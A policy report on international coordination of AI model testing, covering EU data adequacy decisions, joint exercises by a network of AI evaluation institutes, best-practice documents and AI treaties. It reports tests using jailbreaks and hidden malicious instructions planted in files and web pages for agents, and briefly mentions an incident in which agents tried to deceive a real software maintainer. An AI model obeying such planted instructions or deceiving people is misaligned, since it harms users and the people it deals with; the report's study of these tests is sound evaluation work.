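Most adequacy decisions have been less eventful. The Commission recognized Switzerland's data protection as adequate on the same day it approved Safe Harbour, and the Swiss decision is still in force.

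The Commission found Britain's data protection rules adequate on 28 June 2021, after Brexit, in a decision set to expire after four years. In June 2025 it extended the decision by six months to assess a new British data law, and on 19 December 2025 it renewed the decision until the end of 2031, according to CADE Project's *Commission renews data adequacy decisions enabling personal data flows*. An expiry date is a stronger check than a review date because the decision lapses unless the Commission renews it, even if the review is late. But Britain started with EU law on its books, and the Court of Justice has never ruled on the British decision, as it did on the American decisions it struck down.

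Two jurisdictions can also recognize each other's rules as adequate. Japan and the EU did so in January 2019, after Japan's regulator had adopted extra rules for European data, and Brazil and the EU did so in January 2026. Each side makes its own legal decision and can withdraw it. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and Brazil National Data Protection Authority adopted mutual adequacy decisions* dates the start of the EU's formal procedure for Brazil to 5 September 2025, so the procedure took under five months, not counting the earlier talks.

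Sixteen countries and territories and one international organisation, the European Patent Organisation, now hold an EU adequacy decision. Kenya would be the first African country to receive one. It had finished negotiating by November 2026, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, EU move closer to landmark data protection agreement* (2026).

These countries want access to the EU's large market, and some have changed their rules to get it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this way of spreading European rules the Brussels effect. It has also changed US rules, but less deeply. The executive branch created an Ombudsperson and then a review court without legislation from Congress, so a later president can undo much of what the EU obtained.

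### The treaty on the same subject

Data protection also has a multilateral treaty, the Council of Europe's Convention 108. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 member states, separate from the EU. It opened the convention for signature on 28 January 1981, and it entered into force on 1 October 1985, after five ratifications. Countries outside Europe can join, and by 2025 the convention had 55 parties, including Argentina, Mexico, Morocco, Senegal and Uruguay.

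The treaty predates the commercial internet, so the Council of Europe drafted a protocol to modernize it, known as Convention 108+, and opened it for signature on 10 October 2018. At first, every party to the original convention had to ratify the protocol for it to take effect. Since October 2023, 38 ratifications have been enough. In early 2025 it had a little over 30 and was not in force. In roughly the same period, the EU recognized Japan, South Korea and Britain as having adequate data protection, and the United States for the third time.

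Joining Convention 108 helps a country's case for an adequacy decision, but it is neither required nor enough. Article 45 of the GDPR lists international commitments among the things the Commission must consider, and the preamble specifically mentions the convention. Yet Mexico, Morocco and Senegal have joined and have not received a decision, while Japan and South Korea have decisions even though they are not parties. The protocol generally prevents its parties from blocking transfers to each other on privacy grounds, but it exempts states bound by the shared rules of a regional organisation, which in practice means the EU.

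The convention binds 55 states to one another under a common set of basic principles, while an adequacy decision binds only the EU. But the convention has no court of its own, and a country that breaks it does not automatically lose anything as valuable as easy access to European data.

### Fragility or enforcement

The court rulings look like a weakness to anyone who has to plan around them. Thousands of companies built their operations on a decision that one person's complaint could end, and replacing it took nine months the first time and three years the second. Palmer and Benn (2026), in *Protecting privacy as a fundamental right while supporting transatlantic data flows*, explain that Microsoft has intervened on the Commission's side in Latombe's appeal because it believes the framework provides stability and the United States has already made the changes the EU asked for. Nash (2025),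 in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, regards the framework as politically fragile even after the General Court upheld it.

Privacy campaigners can answer that nobody would have enforced the rules without the rulings. In 2013 the Commission knew that Safe Harbour was failing but kept it, and the Irish regulator declined to investigate. The Court had no trade relationship to protect, and the United States offered more after each ruling. Privacy Shield's Ombudsperson had no binding powers, but the agreement that replaced Privacy Shield has a review body that can give orders to the intelligence agencies.

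The second view is closer to the truth, although the enforcement was slow and indirect. Schrems waited 27 months for the first ruling. The immediate burden fell on companies, not on the agencies whose surveillance was at issue, so it put pressure on Washington only through business. noyb considers the third deal largely a copy of the first two, and the deal's record is still too short to show whether that is right. Even so, this is a rare case in which a proven breach led to the loss of a valuable privilege and then to a better offer.

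Much of the instability came from the Commission's choice to approve arrangements with known faults. The Commission had the power to suspend them, which could have been less disruptive than a court ruling with immediate effect, but it did not use that power in either American case. If it had suspended Safe Harbour in 2013 with a few months' notice, companies could have prepared.

### What a decision on AI testing would need

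An adequacy decision is valuable only because it lifts a prohibition. If developers may sell untested models, a finding that American testing is adequate changes nothing for them and gives the US government no reason to improve that testing. A government that wants this kind of influence must first require models to pass an evaluation before release, or at least before public bodies can buy them. It also needs a market that developers are unwilling to lose. The EU has such a market, but Kenya would probably have to act with its neighbours to offer one.

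The government would then have to assess the partner's whole system, including the powers of people outside the testing institute. Safe Harbour failed because the Commission had looked at the scheme and ignored the intelligence agencies. Examining only CAISI's methods would repeat the mistake, since the White House can delay a test, restrict who sees a model or influence what the centre publishes. The September 2026 hold would be evidence in the assessment.

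Independence would be the hardest condition to write. The GDPR requires an independent regulator, and the *Slaughter* ruling shows how quickly another country's constitutional law can change whether its regulator qualifies. CAISI would fail a strict test of independence, and so might AISI, which is part of a British government department. A more useful condition might be that neither the developer nor a minister can change a finding before the partner receives it. The partner could check this by comparing the institute's logs with its reports.

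The decision would also need rules on onward transfers. If Britain shared a hacking evaluation with Japan, it would want to know whether Japan could pass the evaluation to a third government, and on what terms.

A review every four years is too slow for AI. A one-year expiry date, a shorter version of the British model, would force a fresh decision. Events such as a withheld model, a containment failure or a change in who controls the institute should trigger an immediate review. The decision should allow partial suspension, so that a dispute about cyber tests does not end recognition of biology tests. Companies also need a fallback, as they had with standard clauses. For example, a government could accept individual reports after checking them itself.

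Somebody must be able to challenge the decision, and the analogy with personal data is weakest on this point. Schrems could sue because EU law gives every person a right to data protection, but nobody has a comparable right to a properly tested AI model. A member state could ask the Court of Justice to annul an EU decision of this kind without showing that the decision affected it, while a rival developer or an ordinary user would have to show a much closer connection. In Britain, the High Court could quash a minister's decision on judicial review, but a claimant would need a sufficient interest in the matter, and judges would be reluctant to second-guess a technical or security assessment. A government that wants outside enforcement should therefore specify in the law who may bring a challenge, perhaps including consumer groups and the testing institute.

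Even then, a court would be too slow to protect anyone from a particular model. At the pace of Schrems's first case, a ruling on an evaluation from December 2026 would arrive in March 2029, long after the model's successors had replaced it. Courts are better suited to deciding whether the recognition system is sound, so the institute would have to decide within days whether to rely on a single report.

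## Linking institutes into a network and agreeing test methods

An institute can decide within days whether to rely on a foreign report only if it already knows how the foreign testers work. Two institutes can learn this by testing side by side, as the British and American ones did in 2024. But each further partner takes more staff time, and by mid-2024 the same few institutes were forming several bilateral partnerships. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the British–American memorandum, an American dialogue with the EU AI Office on testing tools, and British partnerships with Canada and France.

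At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent to cooperate on AI safety science, and US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced a network of institutes. The network had ten founding members, including Kenya, which had not signed the statement, but not Germany or Italy, which had. The members first met in San Francisco that November.

At first, most of the established institutes had about $10 million a year and 20 to 30 staff, while Britain's had about $65 million. Australia and Kenya had not yet said whether they would found an institute. The Network had no voting rules, so members worked by consensus and chose which projects to join. They have largely followed CSIS's advice to start with a few achievable projects and then develop a common approach to test methods. CSIS gave this advice partly because the law might stop members from sharing sensitive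 information about models.

### Three joint exercises

The first exercise took place just before the San Francisco meeting. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on public benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks that anyone can use). Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports the scores each institute obtained.

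On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the American, British and Singaporean teams all put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model reason step by step. The model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British and 89.9% in the Singaporean. The teams then exchanged code and logs and traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much the model could write before the software cut it off. After they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. About six in ten of the errors Singapore first recorded came from its own test set-up.

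The institutes chose to prompt the model differently on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time tuning detailed instructions, and the model scored 82.7. Singapore used four examples and basic instructions, and the model scored 77.5. Britain used basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. The highest and lowest scores differed by almost ten points even though no institute had made a mistake.

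The members knew that both benchmarks were too easy to separate good models from each other, but this hardly mattered because they were testing their own procedures. The American institute also tested the model in fourteen languages, and the model did far worse in Yoruba and Swahili than in English. The members concluded that native speakers should help with such tests.

Singapore led the second exercise in early 2025 with Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. The United States did not take part. The members, relying heavily on native speakers, translated over 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages and gave them to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports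 that human reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers on average and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English, and weakest against jailbreaks.

The most useful finding for other testers is that automated grading can miss many unacceptable answers. Evaluators often use another language model as the judge because people cannot mark thousands of answers quickly. The judge's grades differed from those of human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. When Japan's team looked more closely at 400 answers from one model, human reviewers found 81 unacceptable, and the judge flagged only 41 of those.

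Local law also affected the test. One prompt was meant to get the model to infringe T. S. Eliot's copyright, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so a helpful answer was harmless there.

The same nine members tested agents in the third exercise and published the results in July 2025, when the Network met in Vancouver (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). Singapore led one half of the exercise, which tested for fraud and leaks of sensitive information with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, and in others the user made a harmless request but the agent came across a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of 46% for a larger closed model and 23% for a smaller open one.

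These rates reflect competence as well as safety. An agent that botched a harmless task counted as failing, even though it did no harm. Conversely, Canada's reviewers suspected that agents resisted some hidden instructions in Farsi only because they could not follow them, and expected safety in Farsi to get worse as models improve.

Britain led the other half, which covered hacking. The British, Australian and EU teams ran two open models on 119 challenges from two benchmarks, Cybench and InterCode, making ten attempts at each challenge with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. They then changed one setting at a time.

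| Change in method | Exercise | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Same rules for reading answers and limiting their length | Pilot, mathematics | Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2% |
| Tuned instructions and step-by-step reasoning instead of basic instructions | Pilot, reading | 82.7 instead of 73.3 |
| AI judge instead of human reviewers | Multilingual | Verdict differed on up to 18.9% of answers in a language |
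| AI judge instead of human reviewers | Agents, fraud and leaks | Verdict differed on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on judge and language |
| More random output (temperature raised from 0.55 to 1.15) | Agents, InterCode | One model's score fell by about 39% |
| Token limit doubled to 5 million | Agents, hacking | Almost no change |
| One tool removed | Agents, hacking | Slightly lower scores, but up to 120 times as many tokens |

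In the detailed analysis by Seah and colleagues, Model E performed worse at a higher temperature. Their list of key findings and the summary on UK AISI's website, *International joint testing exercise*, name Model F instead. An evaluator who read only the summary would draw the wrong conclusion about which model to tune.

The finding on token limits comes from weak models, which solved only about a tenth of the Cybench tasks. The members warned that the finding might not hold for more capable models. In AISI's network simulation less than a year later, Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens, forty times the limit in the joint exercise.

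The tests also had faults. One InterCode prompt named a file that did not exist, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of a fault in the test environment in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's.

Only the pilot shows how much institutes differ when each tests in its own way. Later, Singapore ran most of the tests centrally, Japan and Australia did independent reruns in the second exercise, and the hacking teams agreed on a common set-up before they began. This saved work but gave members less chance to discover disagreements. Future exercises should have at least two institutes test the same model separately before comparing results.

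### A new name and a first agreed text

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the Network's title, adopted its present name and made Britain the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Hersey and Yoo (2025), reporters at the regulatory news service MLex, had seen a draft that described the change as a "re-focus". The British and American institutes had already removed "safety" from their names. In 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI, also removed it from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, The National (2026) reported.

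Two months after San Diego the members published eight points of consensus, set out in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should:

- settle the purpose of a test beforehand
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test
- match the effort they put into elicitation to that purpose
- check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts
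- report each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- state the uncertainty and use realistic conditions
- consider other languages and cultures

Few people would object to these. Five questions stayed open: whether a test needs an explicit account of how an ability could lead to harm, what to do first with limited resources, what to keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole product and not just the model inside it. Institutes would have to settle the questions about secrecy and report templates before they could accept each other's results.

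In July 2026 the members met in Seoul, alongside another machine-learning conference. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), three of them had published essays on the open questions. Canada argued for being open about methods but keeping dangerous test questions and successful jailbreaks secret. France advised testers to ask first which decision a result will inform. Singapore wrote about testing whole products.

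The main result was *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the first best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It is for third-party evaluators, including private firms, who run existing tests that software can grade. Its advice can be summarized in five steps.

1. Write down the purpose of the test and define exactly which ability it measures.
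2. Choose benchmarks that fit. Check that they still separate strong models and that developers have not trained on the questions.
3. Divide the questions into separate sets. Use two to five for exploration, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. Otherwise the testers fit their prompts to the exam.
4. Run several trials and record every setting, including randomness, reasoning effort, the company serving the model and whether its safeguards were on.
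5. Start with small runs, keep full logs and read transcripts. Look for cheating, technical faults and signs that the model has recognized a test. Report the uncertainty.

The document also recommends that evaluators always grade answers in the same way, but it allows them to prompt each model differently to measure its best performance, because a prompt that suits one model can hide what another can do. By this rule, the three institutes' different SQuAD scores measure different things, while the gap in mathematics was an error.

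The members excluded a good deal from the document.

| Kind of testing | Example | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions with automatic grading | Biology questions in the 2024 joint tests | Yes |
| Agents | AISI's simulated corporate network | No, though much of the advice applies |
| Safeguards | Jailbreaks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No |
| Propensity, or what a model tends to do | Whether an agent attacks outsiders unprompted | No |
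| Human uplift | Whether a novice with the model does better than one with a search engine | No |
| Assessment by specialists | Whether a model works at a professional level | No |
| Interpretation of results | Whether three successes in ten attempts are too many | No |

Record-keeping and careful elicitation matter in every kind of test, so the document is useful beyond the first row. But it gives a complete method only for the simplest kind, which matters least to current worries about frontier models. AISI's warning about Mythos Preview rested on an agent test, and its July accident involved propensity. Even perfect agreement on the first row would not change release decisions. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* (2024) argued that a network of institutes could improve safety only with agreed risk thresholds, and the document does not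 interpret scores at all.

The members intend to cover agents next. The first document took 20 months from the Network's launch. If the next takes as long, it will appear in March 2028.

### How a test method spreads

Inspect, AISI's free software, probably spreads methods more quickly than any document. It handles the parts that are the same in every test, such as sending tasks to the model, dealing with errors and saving logs. Singapore has a similar tool, Moonshot, and the pilot used both to see how well they worked together. Singapore used Moonshot for its half of the agent exercise. For the hacking tests, AISI suggested code that translated each model's messages and tool calls into Inspect's format. The best-practice document recommends both tools as examples. The American institute also had some influence on an exercise it did not join, because the testers used its published version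 of Cybench.

Software can spread a method without anyone agreeing to it, because users keep the default for any setting they have not thought about. It can also spread mistakes. If all three pilot institutes had shared the faulty code for reading answers, they would all have got the same low score and had no reason to investigate. The Network is therefore better off with two tools than with one.

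Methods can also spread through joint exercises, staff movement, imitation and pressure from a leading member. All of these lead institutes to test in similar ways, so it is impossible to tell from the similarity alone which one caused it.

| Route | Evidence that would point to it | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tools | Users of one tool choose the same settings, and change them when a new version does | Inspect and Moonshot both in use |
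| Joint exercises | An institute changes its own later tests and gives the exercise as the reason | After the second exercise, members used two AI judges and hid their verdicts from reviewers in the third |
| Staff movement | A method appears soon after someone arrives from an institute that uses it, along with habits nobody wrote down | Britain's agreements with the US and Canada only promise to explore exchanges |
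| Imitation | Outsiders adopt a method without any contact, including parts that do not suit them | Too early to tell for the 2026 document |
| Pressure | Members adopt a method they had opposed after a leading member offers or threatens something | Signs of American influence, but none of a threat |

Pressure is the hardest of these to establish. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the American side said that it took part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that the consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work. The best-practice document draws most heavily on a NIST draft, but the members might have chosen that draft simply because it was thorough and already public.

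The document's wording suggests that the United States did not dictate it. NIST calls capability elicitation "performance optimisation", but the Network uses the British term and took its three-way division of questions from AISI. At least two members therefore shaped the text. Only the other eight members' comments on drafts would show whether they wanted something different, and the Network could publish those comments.

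Banking offers a clearer example of how a bilateral agreement can put pressure on other countries. In January 1987 American and British regulators agreed on a common rule for how much capital banks must hold. Japan and the continental Europeans then had to choose between negotiating and facing a rule written without them. In July 1988 the Basel Committee, a network of banking supervisors, adopted a standard for all its members. Two members of the AI Network could similarly use a bilateral agreement on test methods to press the others to negotiate a common standard.

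### Ninety assessments or ten

The Network's members have agreed on some test methods, but they have not agreed to accept each other's results. If they agreed to accept results pair by pair, *n* members would form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and need *n*(*n* − 1) assessments, because each member of a pair has to assess the other.

| | 10 members | 20 members |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 45 | 190 |
| Assessments if every pair does its own | 90 | 380 |
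| Assessments through a hub | 18 | 38 |
| Joint audits against a common standard | 10 | 20 |

When members assess each other in pairs, doubling the membership more than quadruples the number of assessments. An eleventh member would add ten pairs and therefore twenty assessments, but only one joint audit. At the FDA's 1999 estimate of $530,000 per inspectorate, the 90 assessments among ten members would cost $47.7 million, while ten joint audits would cost $5.3 million.

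The members could avoid much of this if recognition passed along a chain, so that Britain could accept American results because it accepted Singapore's and Singapore accepted America's. It does not, because differences that are tolerable at each link can add up. For example, if each institute accepted any partner whose reading score in the pilot was within six points of its own, Britain (73.3) would accept Singapore (77.5), and Singapore would accept the United States (82.7). But Britain would not accept the United States, because their scores are 9.4 points apart.

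Errors of judgment also accumulate along a chain of assessments. If each assessment independently has a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three in a chain are right is only 73%. Recognition may also cover only some kinds of test. Japan could trust Kenya's tests in Kiswahili, but that would give Britain no reason to trust Kenya's hacking tests.

With a hub, one institute assesses all the others and each of them assesses the hub. Every other pair is then connected by a chain of two links, so the problem of tolerance remains unless the hub measures everyone against one reference. A hub is also a single point of failure. If one of ten members leaves a network in which every pair has its own agreement, 36 of the 45 links remain, but if a hub leaves, none of its network's links do. Britain is the obvious candidate for hub because it is the coordinator and has one of the best-funded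 institutes. However, the 17-day hold of September 2026 would have cut off every member that relied on British tests of new American models.

A common standard keeps differences between institutes from adding up along a chain of agreements. If every institute has to score within three points of an agreed reference result, no two can be more than six points apart, and nobody has to check each pair. With joint audits on the European model, all the members could then use one report on each institute. The members would still have to agree on the reference result, and the SQuAD scores show that this takes more than good software. They would first have to decide whether to measure the AI model's best performance or its ordinary performance.

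### Raustiala's case for networks and Verdier's limits

Legal scholars have argued for decades about how much regulators can achieve by working directly with their foreign counterparts, without a treaty. Kal Raustiala's *The Architecture of International Cooperation* (2002) made an influential case for networks of regulators, using examples from securities, competition and environmental regulation. He argued that networks spread rules and skills from strong regulators to weaker ones, mostly through persuasion and technical help. A practice also becomes more useful to each regulator as others adopt it, which leads more of them to do so. Raustiala expected networks to supplement treaties, for example by filling gaps between them and giving weaker states the skills to comply.

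The law professor Pierre-Hugues Verdier (not Thompson's co-author Daniel Verdier) replied to this optimism in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009). He pointed out that regulators answer to their own governments, legislatures and industries. A network can settle technical questions when its members' interests roughly coincide, but it struggles when an agreement creates losers or members would gain by cheating, because it has no strong means of dividing the burden or enforcing the agreement. His examples included banking supervision, where agreement on capital standards had depended heavily on pressure from the largest markets.

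The best evidence for Raustiala's argument comes from the members with the least access to models, which gained skills at little cost. In late 2024 Kenya had no institute and had not promised to found one. By mid-2025 its team had written ten fraud tasks, reviewed answers in Kiswahili and helped analyse the hacking tests. France, Canada and South Korea ran or analysed variations that the larger institutes had not planned.

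They came, however, from exercises in which nobody had to give up anything valuable. Every model named in the published exercises was already public, and neither the consensus nor the best-practice document promises members access to anything else. Kenya has learned to test a model well but is no closer to testing one before its release. American participation also fits Verdier's account. The United States helped to run the pilot, stayed out of the next two exercises, and came back to host the San Diego meeting, where it worked for a consensus close to its own drafts. A voluntary network cannot penalize a member for this, and would probably lose the member if it tried.

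The network does not include China. China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit in 2023 and attended the Seoul summit, but did not sign the Seoul Declaration. Brookings found the reason unclear and suggested that Beijing might see such arrangements as promoting a Western-centred view of AI governance. Since then the United States has said that one aim of its membership of the network is to counter authoritarian influence, which makes an invitation to China unlikely.

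Under Raustiala's argument, the Network's methods could still reach China, because Inspect and the best-practice document are free and a Chinese institute can use them without joining. If Chinese developers began to publish test results that the Network's members could reproduce, that would be good evidence that methods spread simply because they are useful. Shared methods would not help with access or release decisions, however. Verdier would expect a network to fail on those issues, and this one excludes the country whose developers compete most directly with American ones.

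The Network dropped "safety" from its name after its leading members changed their priorities at home, which supports Verdier in one respect. But the loose arrangement also adapted to changes that might have ended a more rigid one. All ten members still belonged in July 2026, after a change of American president and of American policy on AI.

It is less clear whether the work changed along with the name. The second and third exercises examined whether models refuse harmful requests, but the 2026 document leaves safeguards out and presents testing mainly as a way to support trusted adoption of AI. The members may have begun with the easiest subject, since the 2024 pilot did not test safeguards either. Their guidance on agents will be better evidence. The Network will have changed little more than its name if that guidance covers what agents do without permission, but will have given up part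 of its original purpose if it covers only how well agents complete the tasks businesses give them.

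## Negotiating a multilateral treaty and bringing it into force

The Network cannot make its members share models, and China is not a member. A multilateral treaty could in principle require sharing and bind rival states as well as allies. But it is the slowest instrument available, and much of the delay usually comes after negotiators finish the text.

### From mandate to text

A treaty negotiation needs a mandate, which is a decision by an international body on who will negotiate, about what, and by which voting rule. Governments that dislike the goal can easily stop the negotiation at this stage. In 1995 the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which decides by consensus, agreed on a mandate for a treaty to end the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons. The Conference has never produced a text, because some member has always been willing to block the work.

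The Council of Europe, the human rights organisation behind Convention 108, moved faster with its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. An expert committee finished a paper on what a legal framework could contain in December 2021, and the member governments then ordered a convention. They let the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States, Japan, Canada, Israel and Australia, join the talks. China did not take part. The governments adopted the text on 17 May 2024, about two and a half years after the paper, according to the convention's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024).

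The voting rule affects who joins later. In August 1996 India blocked the nuclear test ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. Adoption by majority could not make India sign, and the treaty cannot enter into force without India.

### Waiting for ratifications

Signing a treaty does not usually bind a state to carry it out. Under the Vienna Convention, a signatory only has to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, and this duty ends once the state makes clear that it will not join. A later government can do this by letter, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

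A state becomes bound by a treaty when it ratifies it, and each state has its own procedure. The US president needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, the British government must give Parliament 21 sitting days to object, and the EU needs the European Parliament's consent. Ratification can be slow even for supporters. The EU signed the AI convention on the day it opened for signature, 5 September 2024, when its own AI Act was already law. The proposal to ratify came nine months later, on 3 June 2025, according to the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025). The European Parliament consented in spring 2026 by 455 votes to 101, as European Interest reported in *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, more than 20 months after signing.

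A multilateral treaty then needs enough ratifications to enter into force. The table covers treaties that depend on inspections, monitoring or expert visits, with the AI convention added for comparison. For treaties not yet in force, the time is counted to 5 December 2026.

| Treaty | Opened for signature | In force | Time | Ratifications needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1 July 1968 | 5 March 1970 | 1 year 8 months | US, UK, Soviet Union and 40 others |
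| European convention on preventing torture | 26 November 1987 | 1 February 1989 | 1 year 2 months | 7 |
| Open Skies Treaty (observation flights) | 24 March 1992 | 1 January 2002 | 9 years 9 months | 20, including the states open to the most flights |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 | 4 years 3 months | 65 |
| Nuclear test ban treaty | 24 September 1996 | No | 30 years 2 months so far | 44 named states |
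| European convention against human trafficking | 16 May 2005 | 1 February 2008 | 2 years 8 months | 10 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 5 September 2024 | No | 2 years 3 months so far | 5 |

The Council of Europe's *Chart of signatures and ratifications of Treaty 197* (2017) lists the dates for the trafficking convention. Requiring few ratifications helps a treaty enter into force sooner, but the slowest treaties are those that require particular states to ratify. The Open Skies Treaty had to wait until November 2001 for Russia and Belarus to ratify. The test ban treaty still lacks ratifications from nine of the 44 states it names, including the United States, China, India and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

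The Chemical Weapons Convention was to take effect 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it. The 65th ratified in October 1996, while the US Senate was still undecided, so the convention would start with or without the United States. If the United States stayed out, it would have no seat on the governing council, its citizens could not work in the inspectorate, and after three years it could not trade certain chemicals with members. The Senate approved the convention on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. A treaty on AI testing that required the United States and China to ratify it would give each a veto. A treaty that could start without them might put pressure on both to join, but they might still stay out.

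Some work can begin before a treaty enters into force. The preparatory commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has built most of a planned worldwide network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories, and the stations detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests. But inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty is in force. States can also apply a treaty provisionally before ratifying it, as members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade did from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

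Even after a treaty enters into force, most countries must pass domestic laws before officials can enter private premises or demand documents. These laws can weaken a strong inspection clause that negotiators secured in the treaty. The 1998 American law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars samples from leaving the country for analysis. Inspectors first visited American commercial plants in 2000, three years after the convention took effect.

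### What the Council of Europe convention requires

The AI convention commits its parties to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 16 requires each party to adopt or keep measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to those values. Parties must also document the risks and monitor them over a system's life. Only one phrase deals with testing, and it obliges parties to "require, where appropriate, testing" of AI systems before first use and after significant changes (Council of Europe, 2024).

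This requires each party to have some testing rules but lets it decide when testing is appropriate. The convention does not specify a test, a tester or a pass mark. It also ties the assessment to a system's "context and intended use", which suits software that screens job applicants better than a frontier model with no single intended use. The explanatory report adds that testing may include giving independent auditors access to parts of a system, but that report is not binding.

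| What governments try to coordinate | Provision in the convention | What a party must do |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Article 16, on risk management | Choose its own methods |
| Access to models | Article 26, on oversight | Give a domestic body the powers it needs, with no right of access for a foreign one |
| Results | Article 25, on cooperation | Exchange relevant information "as appropriate" |
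| Release decisions | Article 16, on moratoria and bans | Assess for itself whether certain uses need one |

Most frontier models come from private firms, for which the convention sets looser requirements than for public bodies. A party must apply the convention in full to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, it can choose between applying the same principles and taking "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary, according to the Council of Europe's explanatory report. Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. The EU has declared that it will apply the principles to companies through its AI Act. Norway will also apply them to companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.

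Three exclusions in the convention cover much of what an AI institute does. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, though these must still respect international law. The convention also excludes national defence, as well as research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Most pre-deployment testing takes place before systems are available for use. A test might come back within scope if it went wrong as AISI's did in July 2026, when agents tried to deceive a real software maintainer.

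Enforcement is light, with no inspections. Parties report to a conference of all members within two years of joining and periodically after that, and they settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention may still be worth having for its purpose of protecting people from harmful uses of AI by governments and employers, since it requires parties to provide remedies for victims and independent domestic oversight. As a model for coordinating frontier evaluation, it offers little more than a forum.

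The convention does not bind anyone yet. In October 2026 it had 21 signatories, and only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch government database Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Britain, the United States, Japan and Canada had signed, while Australia had negotiated but not signed. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not one. If the other four ratifications had arrived on 5 December 2026, the convention would have entered into force on 1 April 2027.

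### Tests that expire before the treaty starts

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that tests whether a model can work out unfamiliar rules. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and frontier models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% using a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, a result that ARC Prize verified and Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). It scored 70.3% on the standard set-up. Either way, by the end of the year the test no longer separated the strongest models from people. The Chemical Weapons Convention took 51 months to enter into force, more than six times as long as the eight months between the test's launch and Astra's result.

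Thresholds can also become outdated before a treaty takes effect. Many proposals for an AI treaty would regulate any model whose training uses more than a set number of calculations, known as a compute threshold. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability fell to a third each year, it would fall about 110-fold over the 4.3 years that the chemical treaty took to enter into force. By then, a threshold of 10^25 operations would exempt models as capable as those that needed slightly more than 10^27 at signature.

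Treaties cope by putting lasting duties in the main text and changeable details in annexes with a quicker procedure. To amend the main text of the Chemical Weapons Convention, its members must hold a special conference at which nobody votes against, and then ratify the change. For a technical change to an annex:

1. A member proposes the change, and the head of the treaty organisation evaluates it within 60 days.
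2. The executive council makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. If the council favours the change and no member objects within another 90 days, it is approved. If somebody objects, all the members decide together, by a two-thirds majority if they cannot reach consensus.
4. The change normally binds everyone 180 days after notice of approval.

Changing the Chemical Weapons Convention's list of chemicals takes about a year if no member objects, but it can take longer. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the list. Three members proposed an addition that October, and the enlarged list took effect in June 2020, 20 months after the proposal.

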